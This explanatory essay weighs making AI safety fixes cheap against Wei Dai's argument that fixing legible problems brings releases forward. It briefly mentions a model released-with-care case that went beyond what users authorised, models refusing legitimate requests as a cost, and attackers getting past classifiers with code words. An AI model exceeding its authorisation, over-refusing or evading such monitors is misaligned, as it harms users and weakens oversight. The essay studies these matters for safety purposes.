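# Making AI Safety Cheap or Withholding Safety Fixes: Two Opposed Theories of Change

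## Two answers to the question of what a safety fix does

AI safety research tries to reduce the harm that advanced AI systems could do, through either misuse or unintended behavior. Much of this research produces fixes, methods that remove or reduce one identified problem. How much good a fix does depends on what AI companies do with it, and people with the same worries about AI disagree about what that will be. Some want to make safe methods so cheap that every developer adopts them. Others argue that a cheap fix for a problem everyone can see removes a reason to wait, so companies release their systems earlier, with flaws that few people understand.

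Suppose a laboratory's testers find that its new model will help with dangerous biology, such as by competently explaining how to make a virus spread more easily. A researcher outside the laboratory has a method that removes this ability. The method costs very little and leaves the model as good as before at everything else. The model also gives slightly bad advice on questions so hard that no human can check the answers. Nobody has noticed this flaw, and the managers who decide about the release would probably not follow an explanation of it. Should the researcher hand over her method?

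On one view, she obviously should. The laboratory was going to release the model anyway, because its competitors are a few months behind and its managers have persuaded themselves that the biology risk is tolerable. The fix only stops the model from helping anyone make a virus. The model still comes out on the same day and still gives slightly bad advice.

On the other view, the laboratory would have held the model back without the fix. An executive or a minister needs no training in computer science to see the danger of a program that improves viruses, and none of them wanted to answer for its release. With the fix, the model comes out in March instead of September, so there are six fewer months in which someone might notice the bad advice before it reaches the public.

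Both views grant that the fix works, that the biology danger is real and that the model has another flaw. They disagree mainly about what the laboratory would have done without the fix. If it would have waited, a further disagreement comes up, about what the extra time is worth. (A developer that releases its model regardless leaves no waiting time to put a value on.) The worth of the time depends in turn on how bad the unnoticed flaws are. Crossing the developer's choice with the gravity of those flaws gives four situations:

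| | The remaining flaws are minor | The remaining flaws are grave |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fix, the developer ships | The fix removes the biology danger, and little else was wrong with the model. | The fix removes the biology danger. The grave flaws reach the public on the same day with or without it. |
| Without the fix, the developer waits | The fix brings forward the release of a fairly safe model, and users get its benefits sooner. | The fix ends the wait, and the grave flaws reach the public sooner. |

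The fix risks doing net harm in only one of these four situations, where the developer would otherwise have waited and the remaining flaws are grave. The fix could still be harmful on balance, because that situation may be the most likely of the four and the harm in it may outweigh the fix's total benefit in the other three.

Even in that case, the harm is not certain. Six months of waiting help only if somebody spends them looking for the bad advice, or if the tools for finding it improve in the meantime. The wait does little good if the laboratory's staff spend it on a larger model with the same flaw, or if a rival releases something equally flawed in May. The wait might also have been shorter anyway. If the laboratory's own engineers would have produced an equivalent method by April, the researcher's method brings the release forward by one month instead of six.

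Real developers also have options between shipping a model and waiting. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. In the months between, a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. The researcher also has options besides handing over her method or withholding it. Few people recommend withholding it. Those who fear the last situation in the table mostly urge researchers to work instead on problems that decision-makers do not yet see.

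### A real fix for dangerous biology

The example is realistic. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all increasing their work on biological risk. Their usual safeguards operate outside the model, which may already have the dangerous knowledge. Software detects and blocks suspicious queries, and staff vet users who want access to advanced capabilities.

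A cheaper kind of fix came from outside these companies, from researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning the knowledge in the first place. They first searched every training document for terms from a list of suspect biology words. About 92% of the documents had too few of these terms to matter and were kept without further checks. The researchers could then either discard the rest or pass them to a small classifier, which judged from the content whether each document was dangerous or ordinary biology. Even with the classifier, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

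The team then trained models from scratch on the filtered data and tested them on biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. The models did poorly on these questions, as intended, and the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to teach the knowledge back, through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge in a model that already has it, failed after less than a tenth as much training. One reservation is that the models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were small compared with the leading commercial systems.

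This fix has more limits than the imaginary one. A filter works only on text that a model has not yet been trained on, so a laboratory with a finished model would have to train it again. Filtering is therefore cheap for the next model but very expensive for the present one. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it with the question, for instance through a search tool, and they recommend filtering as one of several layers of defence. A manager who took it for a complete solution would release the model with part of the visible problem still in place. Filtering may also hinder medicine. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times that the information behind a bioweapon is also used to make antidotes and vaccines.

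Some developers have adopted filtering anyway. It has been the preferred safeguard for models that learn from genetic and protein sequences, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. These cases show that developers do adopt cheap filters. It is much harder to find out whether Evo 2's developers would otherwise have released it unfiltered or kept it in the laboratory, and the researcher's decision depends on the answer.

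### Terms

Both views are theories of change, or accounts of how a piece of work is supposed to lead, step by step, to a better outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the phrase for his company's founding idea, which includes the claim that rivals can adopt a safety method once somebody has published it.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave in line with human values and intentions. OpenAI cited an alignment problem when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, saying that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The biology example is strictly misuse, since the model does exactly what its user wants, but the dispute about fixes is much the same for both kinds of problem.

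Release means making a model available to people outside the company, and deployment means putting it to use anywhere, including inside the company, so a company can deploy a model without releasing it. In November 2026 Amodei described a pause in the general release of new models until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, the software that spots harmful requests. He also described a separate delay to full internal deployment of a model, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. In the example, "waiting" may therefore be less complete than it sounds. If the laboratory keeps its model from the public but lets its own engineers rely on it, the bad advice starts to affect their work before any release.

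A company that delays a model, or adds safeguards to it, may lose customers to a competitor that does not. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he calls even a six-week delay substantial. Constantin reports that Amodei has also said Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough for rivals to use them as a selling point against the company. Amodei has an interest in showing how much his company gives up by being cautious, but both remarks fit what one would expect of companies selling similar products.

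The expected value of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of a hundred lives saved. The researcher cannot know which row or column of the table she is in. To estimate the fix's expected value, she has to estimate the probability of each of the four situations and roughly how much good or harm the fix does in each.

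The terms "legible" and "illegible" come from Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, so they are unlikely to allow release while it looks unsolved. If they miss a problem or do not understand it, it is illegible and does not hold back release. In the example, the virus advice is legible and the unnoticed bad advice is illegible. Dai admits that legibility is a matter of degree and treats it as two categories for simplicity. A problem's legibility does not determine how dangerous it is. The table needs its left-hand column because an illegible flaw may turn out to be trivial.

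Dai's definition of a legible problem includes a prediction that decision-makers will delay release while such a problem remains unsolved. A reader who replied to the post called this the halt assumption and doubted that it holds. The assumption corresponds to the lower row of the table.

### How the dispute developed

The disagreement took its present form between 2019 and 2025. According to Wiktionary, the term *alignment tax* first appeared in a talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano on 29 August 2019. The tax is the extra money or time that a safe AI system takes, or the performance it loses, compared with an otherwise similar unsafe one. Christiano wanted research to lower it, and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In January 2023, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended his earlier work on reinforcement learning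 from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, against critics who thought such research had done more harm than good. The following year, *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), compared some safety measures to chalk that helps a rock climber who is bound to fall, so that she falls from higher up. *Philosophical Studies* published the argument as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025). In November 2025 Dai put the worry in terms of release dates, arguing that work on highly legible problems can have negative expected value because it leaves less time for the illegible ones. He suspected that someone had made the argument before, perhaps in the dispute over RLHF, and saw his own contribution as partly generalising it and giving it a convenient name.

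## Making safe methods cheap so that competitors adopt them

The argument for sharing a cheap safety fix starts from the alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system safe. A developer that finds this cost too high will release the unsafe system. If researchers can lower the cost enough, the same developer will release the safe one, without anyone having to persuade its managers to care more about safety.

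### What the tax consists of

The alignment tax entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published his argument, counts extra computation as a cost, along with money, time and lost performance. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay that draws on OpenAI's experience of training language models, sorts the costs into three groups. A performance tax is whatever the model loses at some task when it is made safer. A development tax is the expense of the safety work, including researchers' time and wages for the people who rate the model's answers. The third cost is delay, because customers would have paid to use the unaligned model in the meantime. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already asked the matching question of whether safe systems can keep up with unsafe ones in performance, cost and date.

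The essay's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. The essay warns against expecting such savings to continue, because these training methods will stop working at some point and people will struggle to check the answers of more capable models.

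A model that refuses a legitimate request also performs worse, at least for the person who asked. This loss is easy to overlook because the usual tests of a model's abilities measure how well it answers and may contain nothing it would refuse.

To compare such different losses, the essay converts lost performance into computation. Suppose that a safer model has become worse at writing code, but catches up if it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better one. It then needs twice the computation, which makes the tax 100%. If it needs four attempts, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (The essay gives 40%, but that figure includes the first attempt, which the model would have made anyway.)

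LessWrong's entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so a developer has no reason to deploy the unsafe one. With a total tax, the safe system does nothing useful, and the developer has to choose between unsafe AI and no AI. Real methods fall somewhere between, though *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax could be below zero, because a method that makes a model safer might also make it better at its job.

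A method's tax may change as models improve. *Safety tax functions* treats the tax as a function of how capable the technology is. In this framework, "solving" alignment means that the tax disappears beyond some level of capability, while "paying a tax" in the ordinary sense means that safety takes up a steady share of resources indefinitely. The tax could also rise with capability. A filter that imposes a 1% tax on this year's model may impose a much larger one on a later model that can work out the biology the filter removed.

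### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. The first is to get developers to pay it. This includes persuading individual developers and helping groups of them coordinate so that they all pay together, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The second is to reduce the tax until developers would pay it anyway.

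Researchers can reduce the alignment tax in two ways. They can speed up progress on kinds of AI system that may be easier to align, so that a developer who chooses them does not fall behind, or they can make the systems that developers already build easier to align. The researcher with the cheap biology fix is doing the second. If she instead tried to convince the laboratory's managers to accept an expensive fix, or lobbied for a law that required one, she would be working on getting the tax paid.

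A developer adopts a safe method when the safety tax is below its willingness to pay, which is the largest tax it will accept before it releases the unsafe version instead. If the tax is too high, researchers can lower it or persuade developers to accept more, and progress on either reduces how much the other must achieve. Those who favour lowering the tax think it is usually easier, since a technical result can reach every developer at once, while each developer has to be persuaded separately.

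### The argument for reducing it

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A developer compares the tax on a safe method with its willingness to pay, and adopts the method if the tax is lower.
2. Competition keeps willingness to pay low, and it differs from one developer to the next.
3. A lower tax therefore brings in more developers.
4. The method removes a danger that these developers would otherwise have released.
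5. If the method also leads to earlier releases, the harm from them does not cancel the gain.

An illustration with invented developers shows how the premises fit together. Three companies would give up 30%, 10% and 2% of performance for the sake of safety, measured by the extra computation needed to win the performance back. A safe method exists in an expensive and a cheap version. (The two prices are close to those of a real safeguard before and after its developer redesigned it.)

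| | Willingness to pay | Method costing 24% | Method costing 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 30% | Adopts it | Adopts it |
| Middling developer | 10% | Releases without it | Adopts it |
| Careless developer | 2% | Releases without it | Adopts it |

Getting the same result by persuasion would mean raising the middling developer's willingness to pay from 10% to 24%, and the careless developer's from 2% to 24%. The expensive version may also protect less than a third of the market. If the companies begin with equal shares and the careful developer loses a quarter of its customers because its model has become slower and more expensive, only a quarter of all customers then use a model with the safeguard.

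Even a large reduction in the tax may not lead more developers to adopt the safe method. In the illustration, halving the tax from 24% to 12% brings in no one new, because the next developer will accept at most 10%. Adoption rises only when the tax falls to another developer's limit, and those limits are hard to know from outside a company.

### Whether developers weigh the cost at all

Some companies may never compare safe methods with unsafe ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, had seven experts grade nine leading developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's company xAI. If nobody at a company is responsible for a danger, nobody looks for a remedy, however little it costs. A company that sees no danger has no reason to adopt a safe method, even though LessWrong's entry is right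 that a free one would leave no reason to deploy the unsafe system.

Even when someone weighs the alignment tax against the harm that precautions might prevent, the decision is biased against precautions, because the tax is certain and the harm may never happen. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out that companies may wish in hindsight that they had taken precautions, but that beforehand they think more about a faster rival, or about the chance that the precautions will turn out to be unnecessary.

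Defenders of cheap methods can reply that their argument only requires developers to be more likely to adopt a method when it costs less, even if nobody formally weighs costs against benefits. An engineer can add a safeguard with 1% overhead without asking for a larger budget, whereas one with 24% overhead needs approval from people who have other uses for the money. A cheap method can also become the default. If somebody published a good training dataset with the dangerous biology already removed, a company that had never considered biological risks would adopt the filter by downloading the data. This reply seems right, but it makes price only one of the things that matter. For the least interested companies, somebody also has to make the method nearly effortless to use.

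### What competition does to willingness to pay

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* supports the claim that competition leaves developers willing to accept only a small alignment tax. If rival models are about equally capable, customers who care about a particular ability will switch to a developer that hasn't sacrificed any of it. Switching is easy because many customers access the model through a few lines of code, so even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. The essay's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious restrictions hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely, although the essay acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways.

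Companies' promises provide more recent evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A pause is an extreme form of the delay tax, so companies seem less willing to accept the tax when a rival is close. But promises are an imperfect guide to conduct, and the index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic announced its six-week delay.

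Economists and game theorists have built many models of such races, but few researchers have observed people playing one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with volunteers from an online recruitment platform. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both companies simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

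Unsafe also earned more in each round. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 units of the experiment's currency by choosing Unsafe and 1 by choosing Safe. If the rival chose Unsafe, the amounts were 2 and 0.6. Choosing Safe therefore meant earning 1.4 units less and advancing half a step less, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, with a probability proportional to their share of Unsafe choices. For a player who had always chosen Unsafe, this probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

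The level of danger made little difference. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards was 64.0% in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but this did not happen. They added the 10% group later. Participants' general taste for risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, did not predict their choices in the race either.

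The rival's behavior was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant in only some analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both effects after their predictions had failed, and they call the findings exploratory. In their preregistered regression on attitudes to risk, the rival's influence was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

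The experiment gives modest support to the idea that one careless developer makes others careless. It cannot show how people behave without competition, because every participant had a rival. It also couldn't test whether people choose Safe more often when it costs less, the claim the argument most depends on, because Safe cost everyone the same. A version in which Safe cost one group 1.4 units and another group 0.1 would be much more informative.

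The weak response to danger may still matter for the choice between accepting the tax and reducing it. A ninefold increase in the maximum risk lowered the share of Unsafe choices by less than eight percentage points. If real developers respond as weakly, convincing them that a danger is serious will do little, and reducing the tax looks better by comparison. But volunteers playing for a bonus of at most £5 are a poor proxy for a company's board. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a dangerous model would mostly harm other people.

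The best objection to treating willingness to pay as low is that governments can raise it. A company that would lose customers by paying a 10% tax alone would lose far fewer if the law made its competitors pay it too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concludes that defence against AI-assisted biological attacks may ultimately need government action, because no single company can solve the problem voluntarily. The researcher still has reason to work on her cheap fix rather than switch to legislation, because a legislature will presumably find it easier to require a safeguard that costs 1% than one that costs 24%. Amodei also proposes starting with transparency rules and leaving more specific laws for later, and until those laws pass, developers will decide for themselves whether to adopt a safeguard.

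Developers hope to use AI systems for alignment research, where competition matters much less because a system used inside a laboratory has no customers to lose. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* supposes that this research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget if an unaligned system did it. An alignment tax of 1,000% would raise this to only 11%. Even a tenfold or hundredfold cost may be acceptable for such work, according to the essay, so the case for very cheap methods applies mainly to products on the market.

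### A safeguard whose cost fell

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how far a safety tax can fall. They are programs that monitor conversations with the company's Claude models and block dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples it generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow a question about college chemistry homework, for instance, but not a request to make a banned chemical weapon.

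*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers required 23.7% more computation and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000. That increase is about nineteen conversations, so the figure is less precise than it looks, but a company with millions of users would notice an increase of that size.

Anthropic had been checking users' messages and Claude's answers separately, and attackers exploited this by getting Claude to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. Anthropic's first improvement was a single classifier that read messages and answers together. It cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computation by 50%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

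The engineers then put a check that needs much less computation in front of the classifier. As Claude works on an answer, it produces internal numbers called activations. The new check, called a probe, is a small program that reads these numbers for signs of harmful content. Claude computes them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, and only the conversations it flags go on to the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares the successive designs. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month of real use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

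The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a fortyfold reduction in cost relative to the expensive single classifier. Compared with the 2025 system, the reduction is about twenty-four-fold. Anthropic also found the new system harder to defeat than the old one, so the saving does not seem to have reduced protection, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

Amodei gives a higher figure than 1%, writing that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models and that this cuts into the company's profit margins. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), his essay appeared on 26 January 2026, the same month as the paper on the cheaper system. He may have been referring to the older classifiers, or to smaller models, for which the same classifier makes up a larger share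 of the cost. In the three-company illustration, the middling developer would adopt the safe method at a 5% tax, but the careless one would not.

Anthropic's design is an example of a more general strategy. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* responds to the objection that competitors will undercut any laboratory that pays a large safety tax. It argues that the laboratory can limit expensive safety measures to tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which make up fewer than 1% of the total. If these measures make a task ten times as costly but apply to one task in a hundred, the total cost rises by only 9%. The strategy depends on a cheap, reliable way to identify the right tasks. Anthropic uses the probe for this, so a dangerous request that the probe misses never reaches the better classifier.

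### Whether competitors followed

At least one direct competitor has adopted a comparable method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the company now uses such probes in publicly available versions of Gemini. The paper explicitly cites cost as a reason, noting that monitoring every conversation with a second, comparably capable model could double the expense. In the paper's tests, a probe combined with a language model did better than the language model alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

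In this case, a developer compared prices and chose a cheap safeguard. Kramár and colleagues cite safeguards that Anthropic had already deployed and build on published research about probes, which fits the hope that a method spreads once someone shows that it works. But Google DeepMind might have deployed a monitor anyway. It employs many people who could have developed probes without that help, and it might have paid for a more expensive monitor if no cheap one had existed.

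Other companies have been slower. Amodei credits some of Anthropic's competitors with using classifiers but says that not all companies do. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest how widely companies differ. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic a score of 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. These grades cover governance and whistleblower protection, among other things, as well as safeguards, so a low grade does not prove that a company has rejected any particular cheap method. However, the index reports that the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no safety framework, so none of them has set out in one which safeguards it will use, or when.

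This pattern supports the most serious doubt about lowering the tax, that it may persuade only companies that were already fairly willing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind rank first and third in the index. If the companies at the bottom would accept only a tax close to zero, a reduction from 24% to 1% changes little for them. The evidence so far does not rule this out. One argument for lowering the tax anyway is that some dangers come only from the most capable models, so a safeguard that reaches the leading companies covers much of the danger while they stay ahead. Careless developers may also adopt the method once it becomes a routine part of building a model, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

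For developers that publish their models for anyone to download, the type of safeguard matters as much as its cost. A classifier runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier. Filtering the training data is also cheap and works better here, because the model never learns the dangerous material. Evo 2 and ESM3-open were trained on filtered data, but they are specialised scientific models built by people whose work involves thinking about viruses. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a company selling a general-purpose chatbot would filter its data too.

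Adoption may also be temporary. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping safeguards but all end up worse off, because nothing obliges companies to keep their classifiers and each could save money by switching them off. Making classifiers cheaper also gives companies less reason to do this. A company that removes a safeguard adding 24% to its costs can offer noticeably lower prices, but removing one that adds 1% saves very little, and the company has to explain itself when something goes wrong.

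### Methods that improve the product

Some safety methods need no defence because customers want them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models more helpful as well as more obedient, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size trained without it. The method's alignment tax on performance was negative for most uses.

The spread of a method with a negative tax does not show that developers will pay for safety, since they would have adopted it even if they had cared only about sales. The safety researcher is also less necessary in this case, because a company has its own reasons to look for methods that please customers and would probably have found this one before long. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons offers nothing to the ordinary user and occasionally gets in the way, so its adoption is better evidence that developers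 will pay for safety. Even then the motives can be mixed, because a business customer may prefer a supplier that is unlikely to feature in a scandal.

A developer that adopts a safety method to improve its product will keep the parts that customers like. If the training makes answers both clearer and more cautious, and customers like the clarity but complain about the caution, the company has an incentive to keep the clarity and train away the caution. Someone who hopes to spread safety through better products therefore has to find methods whose safety benefits cannot be separated from what customers like.

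### Whether the adopted method removes a danger

Even if a safe method spreads, it may reduce danger less than the number of adopters suggests, especially when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help making a virus needs only one capable model without the safeguard. If every developer except the most careless one installs it, he can use that developer's model, and the others have taken on the burden of the safeguard for little benefit. Each adoption may therefore do almost no good until the last developer adopts the method too.

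The natural reply is that this makes extremely cheap methods more valuable, because the least willing developer is unlikely to adopt anything else. Partial adoption also helps when the holdout's model is weaker, since attackers then get worse assistance, at least until that developer catches up. The objection is weaker for alignment problems. A model that goes beyond what its users have authorised does harm wherever people use it, so each company that corrects the flaw prevents the harm its own models would have done.

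A safeguard can also fail to remove the danger in the models that have it. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who keep adapting to the defence. They also found that probes trained on short requests work poorly on very long ones, so they had to design new types. A method that costs 1% is still worth having if it stops casual misuse, even if a determined expert can get past it.

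The benefit of a safe method also depends on what the developer would have released without it. People were already using Gemini before Google DeepMind added its probes, so for the existing versions the probes could reduce misuse without bringing any release forward. But managers who know that a cheap monitor is ready may approve a more capable next version sooner than they otherwise would have. In that case, the argument for cheap methods holds only if the earlier release does not cancel the gain in safety.

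## The argument that fixing visible problems brings release forward

If managers approve a more capable model because a cheap monitor is ready, the monitor changes the release date as well as the model. Wei Dai argues that the earlier release can do more harm than the safeguard prevents.

Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems, and he has long contributed to debates about AI safety and decision theory, according to *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy*, an interview with him by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he recalls feeling bad when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. This reaction puzzled him, because he had repeatedly asked for more philosophers to do such work, and his argument grew out of it. He decided that he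 really wanted philosophers to work on problems that company leaders and policymakers do not yet see. He wrote afterwards that alignment work inside AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders of companies and governments will not deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a legible problem looks unsolved. (This is the halt assumption.)
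2. An illegible problem does not hold them back, so there is a high risk that they will deploy a system that still has it.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Researchers needed the lost time to work on the illegible problems.
5. Some illegible problems are so grave that losing this time costs more than the earlier fix gains.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value". He is reasoning about existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. He has in mind the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, or of something more capable. He uses current chatbots only as a guide to how leaders will behave at that point.

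Under the halt assumption, leaders never release a system with the visible problem still in it. In the biology example, the laboratory keeps its model back until somebody has removed the virus advice, so the public gets a model without that advice whether or not the researcher works on the fix. The researcher's fix does not make the released model safer. It moves the release from September to March, which gives users six more months of a useful product. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk will not put much weight on that, so they will see little value in the work even before counting any harm. The value becomes negative if six more months before release would have helped somebody find or fix a grave illegible flaw.

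A laboratory may also be waiting for several fixes. Suppose it would also hold the same model back until July because the model is too good at breaking into computer networks. The biology fix then brings the release forward by only two months, from September to July, and a release in March would also require someone else to fix the hacking problem. Solving a legible problem brings release forward the most when it is the only problem still delaying the model.

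The release date depends on whether a problem looks solved to the people who set the date. A method that only convinced them the problem was solved would bring the release forward as much as one that solved it.

### Legible to whom

Dai found it easy to give examples of problems that are legible to most AI companies, such as a model that expresses a desire to cause human extinction or one that helps terrorists build biological weapons when asked. One reader who had recently spent time on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats wrote that the post had made them care slightly less about protecting against those threats.

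Dai's first example was "wokeness" at xAI. He thought it was probably the most legible problem of all, meaning that it would actually stop a release. Few safety researchers would rank it as the top danger, but the people in charge may refuse to release a model because of their politics or their customers as much as because of the danger.

A problem can be legible to one group and illegible to another, which is why a commenter who writes as interstice called legibility a "two-place word". In interstice's view, people who worry about existential risk already understand enough to conclude that nobody should be building AGI yet. Interstice argued that the public would not permit it if the median voter understood the danger as well as Amodei probably does in private. On this view, the public still has to be persuaded, and some groups had already started working on that. The Machine Intelligence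 Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied AI risk for decades, had switched to public outreach.

Dai agreed that some people were following his logic without stating it, but he saw two problems with leaving it unstated. The first was that nobody could explain to researchers working on legible problems why they should switch. The second was that MIRI itself, he thought, was concentrating too much on a takeover by misaligned AI, a danger that is very legible to MIRI's staff but much less so to the public. If MIRI convinces the public that this danger is the reason to wait, and somebody then finds a way to align AI, the public will see no reason to keep waiting, even though other grave problems remain. A campaign can therefore lead to release before those problems are solved, just as a technical fix can.

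### What the illegible problems are

Dai's post contains no examples of illegible problems, and readers kept asking for some. One wrote that without examples, a cynic would see only navel-gazers who think navel-gazing is essential. Dai replied that examples are inherently hard to give, because most people will fail to understand or will dismiss a problem that seems real to him but is illegible to them, and the discussion will be about the example instead of the argument.

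He nevertheless published a list a few days later. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* has twenty-five entries in four groups, covering open problems in philosophy, flaws in particular alignment ideas, dangers that arise from human nature together with the design of AI, and strategy. Three of them show what managers would be up against:

- AI may give some people enormous power, for instance over future space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and the power may corrupt their values or reveal bad ones that they already had. An AI that obeys such a person perfectly could pass every test of obedience.
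- Human morality is often the result of status games that amplify random parts of what people value, with frightening results. An AI that faithfully served people's moral views would serve these too.
- AI systems that help with safety research will need to be good at philosophy, and so will those that people consult about what to do once AGI exists. Philosophers do not agree on the answers, so nobody has a reliable way to mark an AI's work.

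In each case a laboratory's testers have little to measure, and a manager who asks for a demonstration will probably not get one. Dai says some of the problems on his list have become more legible over the years, perhaps partly through his efforts, while others remain illegible to many important groups. He admits feeling somewhat hopeless about making all of them legible to the people who matter. Future AI advisers might understand problems that human leaders do not, but they would have to be good at philosophy, and making AI good at philosophy is one of the problems on the list.

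One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* proposed four sources of illegibility and said there may be others. A problem may affect future systems but not today's. It may be conceptually hard, so that people see it only after following a long chain of reasoning. It may be hidden by a false assumption about how existing systems work. Or it may be emotionally or politically inconvenient.

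These call for different remedies. A problem that only affects future systems may become visible on its own when those systems arrive, though possibly too late. A conceptually difficult one needs a good explanation, and a false assumption needs an experiment that contradicts it. If a problem is inconvenient, a better explanation may not help, because the listener already understands it well enough to ignore it. Another commenter went further and doubted that a problem has to be illegible to be overlooked, since people under the right incentives can be remarkably good at not noticing things that are perfectly understandable. Such a problem would not delay release either, so it also counts as illegible by the definition used here.

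### Making a problem legible

According to Dai, making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. Under the halt assumption, leaders who understand the problem will wait until somebody has solved it. Explaining a problem is also easier than solving it. A researcher who finds a fix for the bad advice in the biology example still has to get the laboratory to use it, and managers who do not understand the problem have no reason to spend money on the fix. Dai therefore ranks explaining illegible problems above solving them, and both above work on legible problems. His ranking assumes that the problems are otherwise equal, for instance in how much progress researchers can make on them.

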